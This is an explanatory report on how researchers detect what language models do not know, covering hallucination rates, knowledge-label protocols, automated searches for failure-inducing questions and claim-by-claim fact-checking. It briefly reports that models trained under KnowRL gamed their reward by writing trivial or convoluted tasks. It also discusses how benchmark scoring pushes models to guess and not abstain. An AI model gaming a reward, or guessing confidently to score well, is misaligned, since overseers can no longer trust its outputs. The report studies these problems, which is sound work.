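# Detecting what a language model does not know: external evidence and internal signals

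## What does it mean for a language model not to know something?

Knowledge-gap detection means automatically finding the questions a language model cannot answer correctly from what it learned in training. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, so readers who don't already know the answer get little help from the wording, and researchers look for other evidence. Some check the answer against documents, databases or other models. Others use only the model's own answers, the probabilities behind them, and the numbers it computes while producing them.

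The problem has shrunk but remains. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a late-2026 test of factual recall across professional subjects, the best score is 79% correct, by Claude Fable 5.2. Models differ more in how they handle the questions they can't get right. Some hallucinate, which means they present a false or unsupported statement as fact. Others abstain, which means they decline to answer or say they don't know. Artificial Analysis defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and abstentions. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but a model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, comes third with 8%, presumably because it often declines to answer.

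### How a model stores a fact

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. For example, after "The best pet is a", "dog" might get a probability of 0.4 and "cat" 0.3 (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). The program running the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding), or it can draw at random according to the probabilities (sampling). A setting called temperature controls how likely sampling is to pick less probable tokens. With sampling, the same question can get different answers each time, and many detection methods depend on this.

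The probabilities come from the model's weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust during training until the model predicts a huge body of text well. The weights hold whatever the model knows about the world. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* points out that they also hold the mistakes and outdated claims in the training text. That text ends at a cutoff date, so the weights hold nothing from anything written later.

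There is no table of facts in there to consult. A model processes text in a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents each token by a list of numbers, the hidden state. A layer works by addition:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part transforms each token's hidden state separately. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealized account of how these parts recall a fact. When the model processes "Michael Jordan", a pattern that stands for the man appears in the hidden state of the token "Jordan". The MLP's weights link this pattern to patterns for facts about him, which the MLP adds to the hidden state. Later layers can then use them to predict a word such as "basketball".

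Fact retrieval in real models is messier. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, gave two mid-sized open models prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They searched for a minimal set of layers that had to process the name for the model to still answer "German". To rule a layer out, they fed it hidden states from a run about someone else, such as Bill Gates, and checked that the answer didn't change to "English". For the majority of facts, no single layer was enough, and the necessary layers were often not next to each other. Most facts could also be retrieved through at least one other set of layers. Researchers therefore can't directly check whether a model contains a given fact, and have to infer it from the model's answers or from statistical patterns in its hidden states.

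### Why the answer comes out fluent anyway

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. The chatbots gave a term from statistics, an investment fund and a group purchase. All three were wrong, and none of the chatbots answered that it did not know.

Part of their explanation lies in next-word training itself. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur endlessly in the training text, but a stranger's birthday follows from nothing. A model that has learned how sentences about birthdays go will give some probability to dates, whether or not it has ever seen the right one. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound by using the model as a classifier. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it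 a probability above 1/|E|. Test this classifier on an even mix of true statements and random errors, and call its misclassification rate err_iiv (for "is it valid"). The share of errors in the text that the model generates then satisfies

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and is usually small after the first stage of training. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the model never saw the dates, the classifier can do little better than a coin toss, err_iiv approaches one half, and nearly everything the model generates about those birthdays is wrong. A related result concerns facts that occur only once: if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. Capital cities, which turn up all the time,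 rarely cause trouble. These results assume error-free training data, which makes them conservative, but they only cover a model fresh from next-word training.

Developers train models further after that, and could teach them to abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmark scoring for the continued guessing. Most popular benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A model with probability p of being right can expect p points from a guess and zero from "I don't know", so guessing is the better strategy even when p is small. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. If a wrong answer lost L points, guessing would have a higher expected score than abstaining only when p is greater than L/(1+L),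 which is 75% for a penalty of three points. The 4% rate on AA-Omniscience suggests that developers can train much of the guessing away when they want to, though many models still guess.

### Known, weak and unknown

Since nobody can look a fact up in the weights, researchers define knowledge by behavior. A knowledge gap is a fact that a model cannot reliably give when asked a clear question that has an answer. The usual way to measure this reliability goes back to Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They put each question to a model in ten prompts, each with its own set of four solved examples. For each prompt they took one greedy answer and sixteen sampled ones, and compared them all with the reference answer. A fact is HighlyKnown if every greedy answer is right, MaybeKnown if only some are, WeaklyKnown if no greedy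 answer is right but at least one sampled answer is, and Unknown if no answer is right. For example, when the model was asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, its greedy answers included "film director" and "actor", but the correct answer, "journalist", appeared only among the sampled answers, so that fact is WeaklyKnown. In their data, 36% of the facts were Unknown and 24% were HighlyKnown.

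Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, use a simpler version of this protocol, with eight sampled answers and three labels. A fact is known if at least 75% of the answers are correct, weak if at least 25% are, and unknown otherwise. Suppose someone asks a model about Scott McGrew eight times:

- "Journalist" comes up six times. That is 6/8, or 75%, and the fact is known.
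- It comes up three times, or 37.5%. The fact is weak.
- It comes up once, or 12.5%. The fact is unknown.

Under the 2024 rules, the last of these would still be WeaklyKnown, because Gekhman and colleagues treat even one correct answer as a sign that the model has some association with the fact. The two studies therefore set different thresholds for "Unknown", and their percentages aren't directly comparable.

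Eight answers are also a small sample. A model that gives the right answer 75% of the time in the long run will get six or more out of eight only about 68% of the time, so the fact will lose its "known" label by chance roughly one time in three. When Aijaz and colleagues drew fresh answers to test their labels, the unknown labels were 98.9% stable and the weak ones only 59.6%. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) avoids the middle categories by keeping only the HighlyKnown and Unknown facts, which gives cleaner labels but leaves out the facts on which a model is most erratic.

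### Four cases behind a wrong answer

A label of "unknown" records that the model fails, but not why. The reason matters because different causes of failure need different remedies and produce different signals for a detector to use.

The simplest case is a fact that the model never learned. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Nobody outside DeepSeek can be sure what was in the training data, but three unrelated dates are what one would expect from a model that never learned the date. Retrieval, which means fetching documents and giving them to the model with the question, can fill a gap like this.

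A model can also store a fact but fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that may correctly answer that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. To separate storage from recall, they gave models the Wikipedia passage leading up to a fact, cut it off just before the answer, and asked for the missing piece. They counted a fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time, either in this form or when asked a question after the same passage. They counted it as known if the model was right more than half the time on each of four ordinary questions, two in each direction. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts tested, but could not recall 25–33% of them without "thinking" (writing out intermediate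 steps first). With thinking, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

The facts behind that result came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favor as training material, so it may overstate how often current models have seen a fact and only fail to recall it. Results for obscure facts look different. Aijaz and colleagues tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and found 67–93% of them unknown, depending on the model and the language of the question. They argue that most of this knowledge is missing and not just hard to reach, because all eight answers were wrong for 91–98% of the unknown facts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they never gave the models the original passage, and a model that had stored a fact but needed the right cue to recall it would also fail all eight times. How many of the failures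 on obscure facts come from storage and how many from recall is still unknown, although, as they point out, the gap is real for users either way.

Then there are errors that a model holds with confidence. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, describe a model with training data up to September 2023. Asked about the latest Summer Olympics, it answers Tokyo, in 2021. By the end of 2024 the right answer was Paris. Nothing in the model's training data contradicts Tokyo, so it would very likely give the same answer eight times out of eight. The fact gets the label "unknown", just like the birthday, but the birthday answers scatter and the Olympics answers agree. A method that looks for disagreement would catch the one and miss the other. (Bang and colleagues would not call the Tokyo answer a hallucination, because it matches what the model learned. By the ordinary definition, a false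 statement that a model presents as fact, it is one.)

Finally, some questions are unanswerable, meaning that they have no correct answer because they rest on a false premise, lack needed information or ask what nobody knows. Bang and colleagues also asked for information about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong, and the model in their example described its unique collection of novels. This isn't a knowledge gap, since no amount of reading about Hong Kong bookstores would supply the missing answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, scores unanswerable questions and knowledge gaps separately. One score depends only on the question and measures whether anyone could answer it, and another measures how confident the model is in its particular answer. Either problem can be reason enough to abstain, and unanswerable questions have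 their own test sets.

### How the cases fit the standard taxonomy

The most formal attempt to sort all this out is a survey by Li and colleagues, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024). They represent a piece of knowledge k by the set Q of all question-and-answer pairs that express it. Testers can only ever try some of these, a smaller set Q̂. The model passes on a pair (q, a) if it gives the right answer a probability above some threshold, P(a|q) > ε. Four types follow:

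- Prompt-agnostic known knowledge: the model passes on every pair in Q̂.
- Prompt-sensitive known knowledge: it fails on some pair in Q̂, but there is some pair in Q on which it passes.
- Model-specific unknown knowledge: it fails on every pair in Q, although people know the answer.
- Model-agnostic unknown knowledge: Q is empty, because no human knows the answer.

Where the model passes on everything there is no gap to find. The four cases line up with the other types only in part.

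| Case | Example | Repeated answers | Type in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Adam Kalai's birthday | Wrong and scattered | Model-specific unknown |
| Stored, not recalled | The band at the Boardwalk | Right under some phrasings | Prompt-sensitive known |
| Confident error | The latest Summer Olympics | Wrong and probably alike | None of its own |
| No answer | The Storyhouse bookstore | Invented details | Model-agnostic unknown, roughly |

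Confident errors have no separate category because the formulas use only the probability of the right answer. A model that puts 95% on Tokyo and a model that spreads its probability across every date in the calendar fall into the same type, as long as the right answer gets less than ε. Li and colleagues discuss overconfidence as a form of bad behavior, but they leave "unknown unknowns" undefined because, they say, hardly anyone has studied them. This omission is unfortunate for detection, since errors that a model repeats with confidence are the least likely to be detectable from its own answers. The bookstore example also fits poorly, because the definition covers things that nobody knows, and people can know that a shop doesn't exist.

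Model-specific unknown knowledge is defined as failure on every possible phrasing of a question, and nobody can try them all. One correct answer is enough to show that a model has stored a fact, unless it was a lucky guess, but the fact may still be stored after any number of wrong answers. In practice, calling a fact "never learned" means only that nobody has yet found a prompt that elicits it.

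### Intrinsic and extrinsic

Methods for finding gaps in a model's knowledge differ in what they use when judging whether the model knows something. An extrinsic method uses something outside the model, such as reference answers, documents, databases, usage statistics or other models. An intrinsic method uses only the model's own answers, token probabilities, stated confidence or internal states. For example, checking the model's answer for Kalai's birthday against a database is extrinsic, while asking the model three times and noticing that the dates disagree is intrinsic. The known, weak and unknown labels are extrinsic even though they rest on repeated sampling, because assigning them requires comparing the samples with a reference answer.

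"Extrinsic" and "intrinsic" can also describe where the test questions come from. *Into the Unknown* (Ferdinan, Kocoń and Kazienko, 2024), which proposes models that find and fill their own knowledge gaps, calls a method extrinsic if the idea for a question comes from outside the system and intrinsic if the system comes up with it. In the paper's extrinsic method, the model writes questions based on a list of trending search topics. The verdict depends on whether the model's answers to each question agree with one another. A small second model compares the answers, but it only checks for contradictions and supplies no facts. The questions are therefore extrinsic, but the verdict is intrinsic. A method could also do the reverse, with the model coming up with its own questions and a program checking the answers in an encyclopedia. From here on, this report uses both words for the verdict unless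 it is discussing the source of the questions.

Bang and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the text the user supplied, and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data.

### Precision, recall and AUROC

Most detectors produce a score for each question, and a higher score means that a gap is more likely. Take ten questions, of which four are gaps and six are facts that the model knows, and suppose that a detector scores them like this:

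- Gaps: 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3
- Known facts: 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05

The detector needs a cut-off. At 0.45, it flags five questions, three of which are gaps. Precision is the share of flagged questions that are gaps, here 3/5 or 60%. Recall is the share of all gaps that the detector flags, here 3/4 or 75%. Raising the cut-off to 0.75 leaves only two flags, both correct, so precision rises to 100% and recall drops to 50%.

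AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random positive case (here a gap) above a random negative one (here a known fact), so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Four gaps and six known facts make 24 pairs. The gaps scored 0.9 and 0.8 rank above all six known facts, the gap scored 0.6 ranks above five, and the gap scored 0.3 ranks above three. The detector therefore ranks 20 of the 24 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

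Precision also depends on how common gaps are. Flagging all ten questions would give a recall of 100% and a precision of 40% without distinguishing what the model knows from what it doesn't. In the Arabic Wikipedia data, where most facts are unknown, flagging everything gives a precision of 71–88%, which would be a good result for many real detectors.

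## How can a system find questions that a model cannot answer?

A detector judges one question at a time and must be given the questions. A fixed test can only reveal gaps in the areas its designers thought of, a problem that *Beyond Questions* (2026) calls availability bias. People are also poor at guessing where the gaps are. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (Xu, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may handle Baroque music theory well but fail on concrete masonry, because its training data lacks the specialized terms. Several research groups have therefore built systems that look for gaps automatically. Some of these systems have a model write the questions, and others search a large collection of documents.

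### Points in the Unknown

Ferdinan and colleagues wanted a model that could find its own knowledge gaps, look up the missing facts and train on them. They picture human knowledge as a space in which each point is a small piece of knowledge, and call any point the model lacks a Point in the Unknown. In practice, they treat a piece of knowledge as unknown if the model seems to hallucinate when asked a simple question about it.

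To measure this they use SelfCheckGPT, a scorer based on sampling consistency. The model gives one greedy answer to a question x and ten sampled answers at a temperature of 1. A small second model compares the samples with the greedy answer and gives a hallucination score h(x) between 0 (full agreement) and 1 (none), with a threshold at the midpoint:

- Known: h(x) < 0.5
- Unknown: h(x) ≥ 0.5

Scattered guesses therefore count as unknown, but a confident error, like the Tokyo answer about the latest Summer Olympics, counts as known.

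Ferdinan and colleagues compare four methods for coming up with the questions:

- **External prompt:** An outside service supplies topics that are trending on Google, and the model writes a specific question about each.
- **Open generation:** The model proposes topics, then writes a question that it believes it can't answer.
- **Induced generation:** The model proposes topics, then writes six questions about them, using "what", "who", "why", "where", "when" and "how".
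- **Oracle-selected:** A program keeps a map of candidate topics on which related topics lie close together. It picks a random point, and the model writes a question about the topics nearest to it.

They classify methods by the source of the questions and call only external prompts extrinsic, although the model doesn't propose the topics in the oracle-selected method either.

### Scoring a model as a questioner

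Some models are better than others at asking questions that expose their gaps. Ferdinan and colleagues measure this with three scores:

Curiosity = unique questions / all questions

Knowledge-Limit Awareness = questions with a high hallucination score / all questions

Self-Learning Capability = brevity × (Curiosity + Knowledge-Limit Awareness) / 2

The number of unique questions is the number of clusters of similar questions plus the number of questions that fit no cluster. The brevity factor penalizes models that ramble instead of asking one concrete question. It is 1 if the questions' lengths differ from 100 characters by at most 50 on average, falls to 0.5 as the average difference approaches 100, and is 0 if the difference is 100 or more.

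The experiments covered seven models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Each model wrote 3,000 questions with each of the intrinsic methods and 576 with external prompts. Two models had a brevity factor of 0 throughout, which made their overall score 0. For the other five, the table gives the share of questions that the scorer flagged (Knowledge-Limit Awareness) and the overall score for the two best methods.

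| Model | Flagged: open | Flagged: induced | Flagged: oracle | Flagged: external | Overall: oracle | Overall: external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (Intel's version) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| RWKV-5 Eagle 7B | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Phi-3-small | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
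| Phi-3-mini | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

Oracle-selected topics have the higher overall score for every model, and Ferdinan and colleagues conclude that this method is especially effective. But with external prompts, the share of questions flagged as gaps was as high for RWKV-5 Eagle and higher for both Phi-3 models.

The overall advantage comes mostly from Curiosity, but with oracle-selected topics and external prompts, Curiosity mainly measures how varied the supplied topics are and reflects little about the model. A control experiment showed this with a dummy model, a program that always returns the same text for the same prompt. The dummy scored almost 0 on Curiosity with open and induced generation, where the prompts hardly change. It scored 0.98 with oracle-selected topics, slightly more than any of the five models in the table, and 0.62 with external prompts, where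 the five models scored between 0.60 and 0.76. A model that asked short, varied questions and had no gaps would get (0.98 + 0)/2 = 0.49 overall with oracle-selected topics, which is better than either Mistral model did with external prompts.

Variety matters because finding the same gap repeatedly is of little use. A better measure would be the number of distinct gaps found per question asked, which increases with variety only when the questions reveal new gaps.

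"Knowledge-Limit Awareness" is also a misleading name, because a model can score high just by being inconsistent. The version of Mistral 7B without instruction training had the highest scores, 0.76 to 0.82, but it is unlikely to be the model most aware of its limits. Only open generation involves asking the model for a question it can't answer, and it exposed fewer gaps than induced generation in four of the five models.

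### Becoming consistent without becoming correct

Ferdinan and colleagues then ran one full learning cycle with Mistral 7B Instruct. The scorer had flagged 930 of the 3,000 questions on oracle-selected topics, or 922 without duplicates. GPT-4o wrote reference answers, the researchers checked them by hand, and GPT-4o then compared the model's original answers with them. The model's answer was wrong in 639 cases. In the other 283 it was close to the truth, even though the samples had disagreed. If these 283 count as false alarms, the scorer's precision was 69%. Its recall is unknown because nobody checked the 2,070 unflagged questions, which would include any where the model confidently repeats an error.

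The researchers trained the model on pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to avoid. The preferred answer came from GPT-4o if the model had been wrong, and from the model itself if it had only been unsure. After three passes through this data, they retested the model on the same questions. GPT-4o graded the answers, giving one point for a correct answer and half a point for a partly correct one.

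| Model | Hallucination score before | After | Judged correctness before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

After Mistral was trained on the answers to the questions, its hallucination score fell by more than half, but it still earned only 30% of the possible points on those same questions. Phi-3-mini became far more consistent but no more correct. Ferdinan and colleagues say this is because Phi-3-mini could already answer many of the questions at least partly, but a score of 0.39 leaves plenty of room for improvement.

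A model can lower its hallucination score by settling on any answer, right or wrong. Suppose it gives ten different birthdays for the same person before training and the same wrong birthday ten times afterwards. The score drops from near 1 to near 0, and the birthday moves from Unknown to Known, although the model has learned nothing true. The next cycle would then skip the question. Training can therefore turn scattered guesses into confident errors that the scorer misses. The averages don't show how many questions this happened to, but Phi-3-mini's score dropped without a gain in correctness that could explain it. The paper acknowledges that a model can be consistently wrong if its training data repeated an error, and suggests adding a check against outside references. Its results suggest that the learning cycle needs such a check too.

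### Can a model invent a question it would fail?

The poor results of open generation fit with those of *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025), which asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong. Nearly all wrote questions that they could easily answer. A small Llama model asked for the capital of France and explained that it might choose Berlin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the exact value of the gravitational constant, and then got it right. The task was partly self-defeating, because the models also had to supply the correct answer, and a model that can do this will usually know it when asked. Open generation does not have this requirement, but it still did badly in most models.

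Models have some ability to recognize a question they will fail when someone else provides it, but they are worse at thinking of one themselves. When Ezra and colleagues gave models four questions to sort by difficulty, the larger ones put about 70% of pairs in the right order, against 50% for guessing. In *Search2Skill* (2026), four Qwen3 models could either answer a science question directly or search for missing information first. They searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they ended up getting wrong.

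In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) tried to train models to judge their own limits better. A model writes tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges each task eight times. The reward is the share of judgments that agree with the majority, so a split of six to two earns 0.75. It is unclear how much the eight judgments could differ, because the listed settings put their temperature at zero, where a model repeats itself almost exactly. The models soon gamed the reward, for example by writing trivially easy or needlessly complicated tasks, so Kale and Dhami filtered out near-duplicates, garbled text and tasks that mention images or video.

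After 30 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a test made of its own tasks rose from 33.6% to 43.0%. The test comes from Kale and Nadadur's *Line of Duty*, in which models set their own limits and are then checked on whether they stick to them. On SelfAware, an outside collection of answerable and unanswerable questions, the model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 56.1% to 63.1%. Qwen 2.5 7B improved by similar amounts. The SelfAware result is the stronger evidence, because neither the self-written test nor the reward involves checking whether the model can actually do the task.

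The "infeasible" tasks that Kale and Dhami print also have little to do with missing facts. Llama's is to give a definitive account of what caused the Permian–Triassic extinction, backed by irrefutable evidence, which nobody could do. Qwen's is to find the best way to extract social security numbers from customer emails. A model might refuse to help with that, but it probably knows how. Judgments of feasibility can also be fragile. *Mirage of Mastery* reports over 45% inconsistency when researchers made small, logically coherent changes to technical tasks that models had judged they could do.

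### Reinforcement learning as a search method

Another approach is to let a different model ask the questions and learn from the answers. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. GLM-4-9B writes the questions, and the targets are three smaller models with six or seven billion weights. Each round goes as follows:

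1. The program chooses a question, usually the one with the highest expected reward and sometimes a random one.
2. The target model answers, and the program computes the entropy E of the answer from the token probabilities.
3. The program receives a reward and updates its estimate of which questions pay off.

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability. For a single token it is

E = −Σ P(w) log P(w)

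where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. It is 0 if one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The reward is the change in entropy from one answer to the next, |E_previous − E_current|, because Wang and Lu expect the biggest jumps at the boundary between what the model knows and what it doesn't. They place a question within the boundary if the entropy is at most 40 and beyond it if the entropy is at least 170. Of more than 2,000 answers, only about 20% fell in between.

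The examples suggest that this apparently clean separation reflects something other than missing knowledge. "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War?" has an entropy of 27 and counts as within the boundary. "Are there limits to human creativity?" has an entropy of 211 and counts as beyond it, as do questions about the future challenges of telemedicine and about life at the center of the cosmos. None of these last three questions is about a fact that the model failed to learn. The first calls for an essay, the second calls for a list, and the third rests on a doubtful premise.

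Answer length may explain much of the difference. Even a model that spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens would have an entropy of only about 12 nats (17 bits) per token. Values around 200 presumably come from summing entropy over many tokens, so a long answer would get a high score even if the model were fairly sure of each word. A low score doesn't show that the model knows the answer, because the calculation doesn't use a reference answer, and a model that confidently named the wrong treaty would still score within the boundary.

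Wang and Lu also compared their program with human experts and with random questions from a popular science book. Over 50 rounds, the experts and the program both brought the average entropy below 40, the experts sooner, while the random questions never did. This shows that the program can learn to steer a conversation, but it steered toward questions that the model answers with confidence, not toward gaps in its knowledge. Wang and Lu say that rewarding high entropy would reverse this, but with the present measure it might mostly produce more essay questions.

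### Searching a knowledge base for errors

The remaining methods compare the model's answers with reference answers, so they can catch confident errors as well as scattered guesses. But English Wikipedia alone has millions of articles, and asking a model about every paragraph would cost too much. An early solution, *KGLens* (2023), searched a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between things. It used a form of Thompson sampling, a strategy that concentrates on the areas most likely to contain errors while still testing uncertain ones.

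In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) search 7.1 million Wikipedia articles with a method they call stochastic error ascent. The method assumes that a model that fails on one paragraph is likely to fail on similar ones.

1. Pick 40 random paragraphs from 13 broad categories of Wikipedia.
2. Have GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions about each paragraph and rephrase them, for a total of 25 per paragraph.
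3. Put the questions to the model under test. If it gets more than half of them wrong, mark the paragraph as a source error.
4. Find articles similar to the source errors, then the most similar paragraphs within them, and randomly choose 40 of these as the next batch.
5. Drop any source error whose descendants (the errors that the search reached through it) have an average error rate below 50%.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

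Twenty rounds produce 20,000 questions. With GPT-4o as the model under test, writing the questions costs about $33 and answering them about $8, or roughly a fifth of a cent per question in total. When Song and colleagues replaced the similar paragraphs with random ones, the error rate barely rose over the rounds, so the similarity search helps.

Song and colleagues also compared stochastic error ascent with two other methods. AutoBencher retrieves pages on a given topic and turns them into a test. Eight models got an average of 30% of its questions wrong, compared with 38% of the same number of questions from stochastic error ascent. Automated Capability Discovery has a model invent tasks from its own knowledge. Song and colleagues report that stochastic error ascent found 40.7 times as many errors on the same budget, but this figure compares failed tasks with failed paragraphs, which are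 different units. It is still plausible that stochastic error ascent finds more errors, because models are bad at inventing questions that they would fail.

Five students checked 1,000 of the questions against the source paragraphs and found every answer present and correct. This rules out missing or wrong answers as a source of false alarms. But a question can still be unclear to a model that hasn't seen the paragraph, and failing such a question is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

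It is less clear how far errors cluster. Xu and colleagues had a program search about 130,000 subtopics for those on which Gemini models make the most errors. At each step, the program either tested a new subtopic or returned to the one with the highest error rate so far. After testing about 10% of the subtopics, it had found some nearly as hard as the hardest in the whole set. A version that estimated a subtopic's difficulty from others with similar keywords did no better, which suggests that failure on one topic, such as masonry, is weak evidence of failure on a neighboring one, such as roofing. This doesn't directly contradict Song and colleagues, who compared whole paragraphs by meaning, a much finer measure than shared keywords.

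A model that has failed in a subject area is more likely to fail there again. In *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026), ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek wrote test questions for one another over 3,600 rounds. The questioner could see its opponent's earlier results, and had to supply a reference answer and a way to verify it. The opponent saw the question only if three other models all accepted it as valid. If a model had failed before in one of six subject areas, it failed 31.4% of new questions from the same questioner in that area, compared with 7.1% if it hadn't. When the new questions came from a different model, the rates were 18.3% and 3.6%. Many of these questions test reasoning or code, so not every failure is a knowledge gap.

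Models that answered questions well did not necessarily write good ones. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91.3% of the valid questions correctly, but the judges rejected 30% of the questions it wrote. Some of the rejected questions contradicted their own calculations, and others depended on an unstated version of a programming language. The best questioner, GPT-5.5, exposed a failure in 23.1% of its rounds.

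### What each search can reach

GPT-5.5 was also the best at answering, with 98.6% of its opponents' questions correct. This score understates its gaps, since even the best score on AA-Omniscience, whose questions concern specialized facts, is only 79%. A model can't easily write a valid question about a fact it doesn't know, so when models test one another without documents, the facts that all of them lack are likely to go undetected.

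| Search | What settles the verdict | Can reach | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| External prompts (Ferdinan and colleagues) | Agreement among the model's answers | Recent events | Topics that aren't trending, confident errors |
| Oracle-selected topics (Ferdinan and colleagues) | Agreement among the model's answers | Obscure topics | Facts too unfamiliar for the model to ask about, confident errors |
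| Reinforcement learning (Wang and Lu) | Entropy of the answer | Questions that leave the model unsure | Confident errors, the difference between a gap and an open-ended question |
| Stochastic error ascent (Song and colleagues) | Reference answer from Wikipedia | Confident errors, obscure facts | Facts outside Wikipedia, errors unlike those already found |
| Models testing one another (Chen and colleagues) | Reference answer accepted by three judges | Weak subject areas, failures of reasoning | Facts that the questioner doesn't know |

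Stochastic error ascent covers the widest range of ordinary facts, but what it finds depends on where it starts. If none of the first 40 paragraphs leads toward a model's weakness in, say, Mongolian law, the search may never find it. Song and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by training a small model to predict which questions the target model would fail, but its accuracy stayed below 70%.

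None of these searches measures how much a model doesn't know. The 38% error rate comes from questions chosen because the models were likely to fail them, so the rate for Wikipedia as a whole should be lower. Estimating that rate would require drawing paragraphs at random, even though random draws are a poor way to find many gaps.

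## How can outside evidence show that a model lacks knowledge?

An extrinsic method checks a model's answer against outside evidence. The simplest option is a reference answer prepared in advance, such as "journalist" for Scott McGrew's job. A correct answer may be worded differently, so a second language model usually judges whether, for example, "news reporter" matches the reference.

Tests such as SimpleQA grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 SimpleQA questions to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. It declined to answer 81.2%, answered 3.4% correctly and got 15.4% wrong. The model probably lacks most of the facts it declined to give, so counting only wrong answers would miss most of what it doesn't know.

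Reference answers exist only for questions that somebody has prepared. For a longer text on any subject, a checker has to find the evidence itself:

1. Get an answer from the model.
2. Split the answer into single claims.
3. Look for evidence on each claim.
4. Judge each claim as supported, contradicted or without evidence.
5. Infer which of the failures are knowledge gaps.

Most fact-checking systems stop after the fourth step, because they are built to score a text and not the knowledge behind it.

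### Checking one claim at a time

A long answer is rarely all true or all false. When Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had people check biographies written by ChatGPT, 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore split each text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and scored it as

FActScore = claims supported by the source / all claims

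A model's score is the average over the texts it writes, excluding cases where it declines. The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies as the texts and Wikipedia as the source because they come fairly close to meeting these assumptions.

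For "FActScore" (Min et al., 2023), three systems wrote biographies of 183 people, and freelancers checked each claim against Wikipedia at a cost of about $4 per biography. Pairs of freelancers agreed on 88–96% of the labels, depending on the system. A system's score is the average percentage of claims in a biography that Wikipedia supports. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

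Irrelevant claims lower these scores. Perplexity often copied search results that had little to do with the person, and leaving out its irrelevant claims would raise its score to about 85%.

Min and colleagues also automated the check, using a program that retrieves Wikipedia passages and a language model that judges each claim. Its estimates of a model's overall score were off by less than 2%, which is accurate enough for ranking models. Finding gaps in a model's knowledge depends on the individual verdicts, which can be less accurate than the overall score because a wrongly accepted claim and a wrongly rejected one cancel out in the average.

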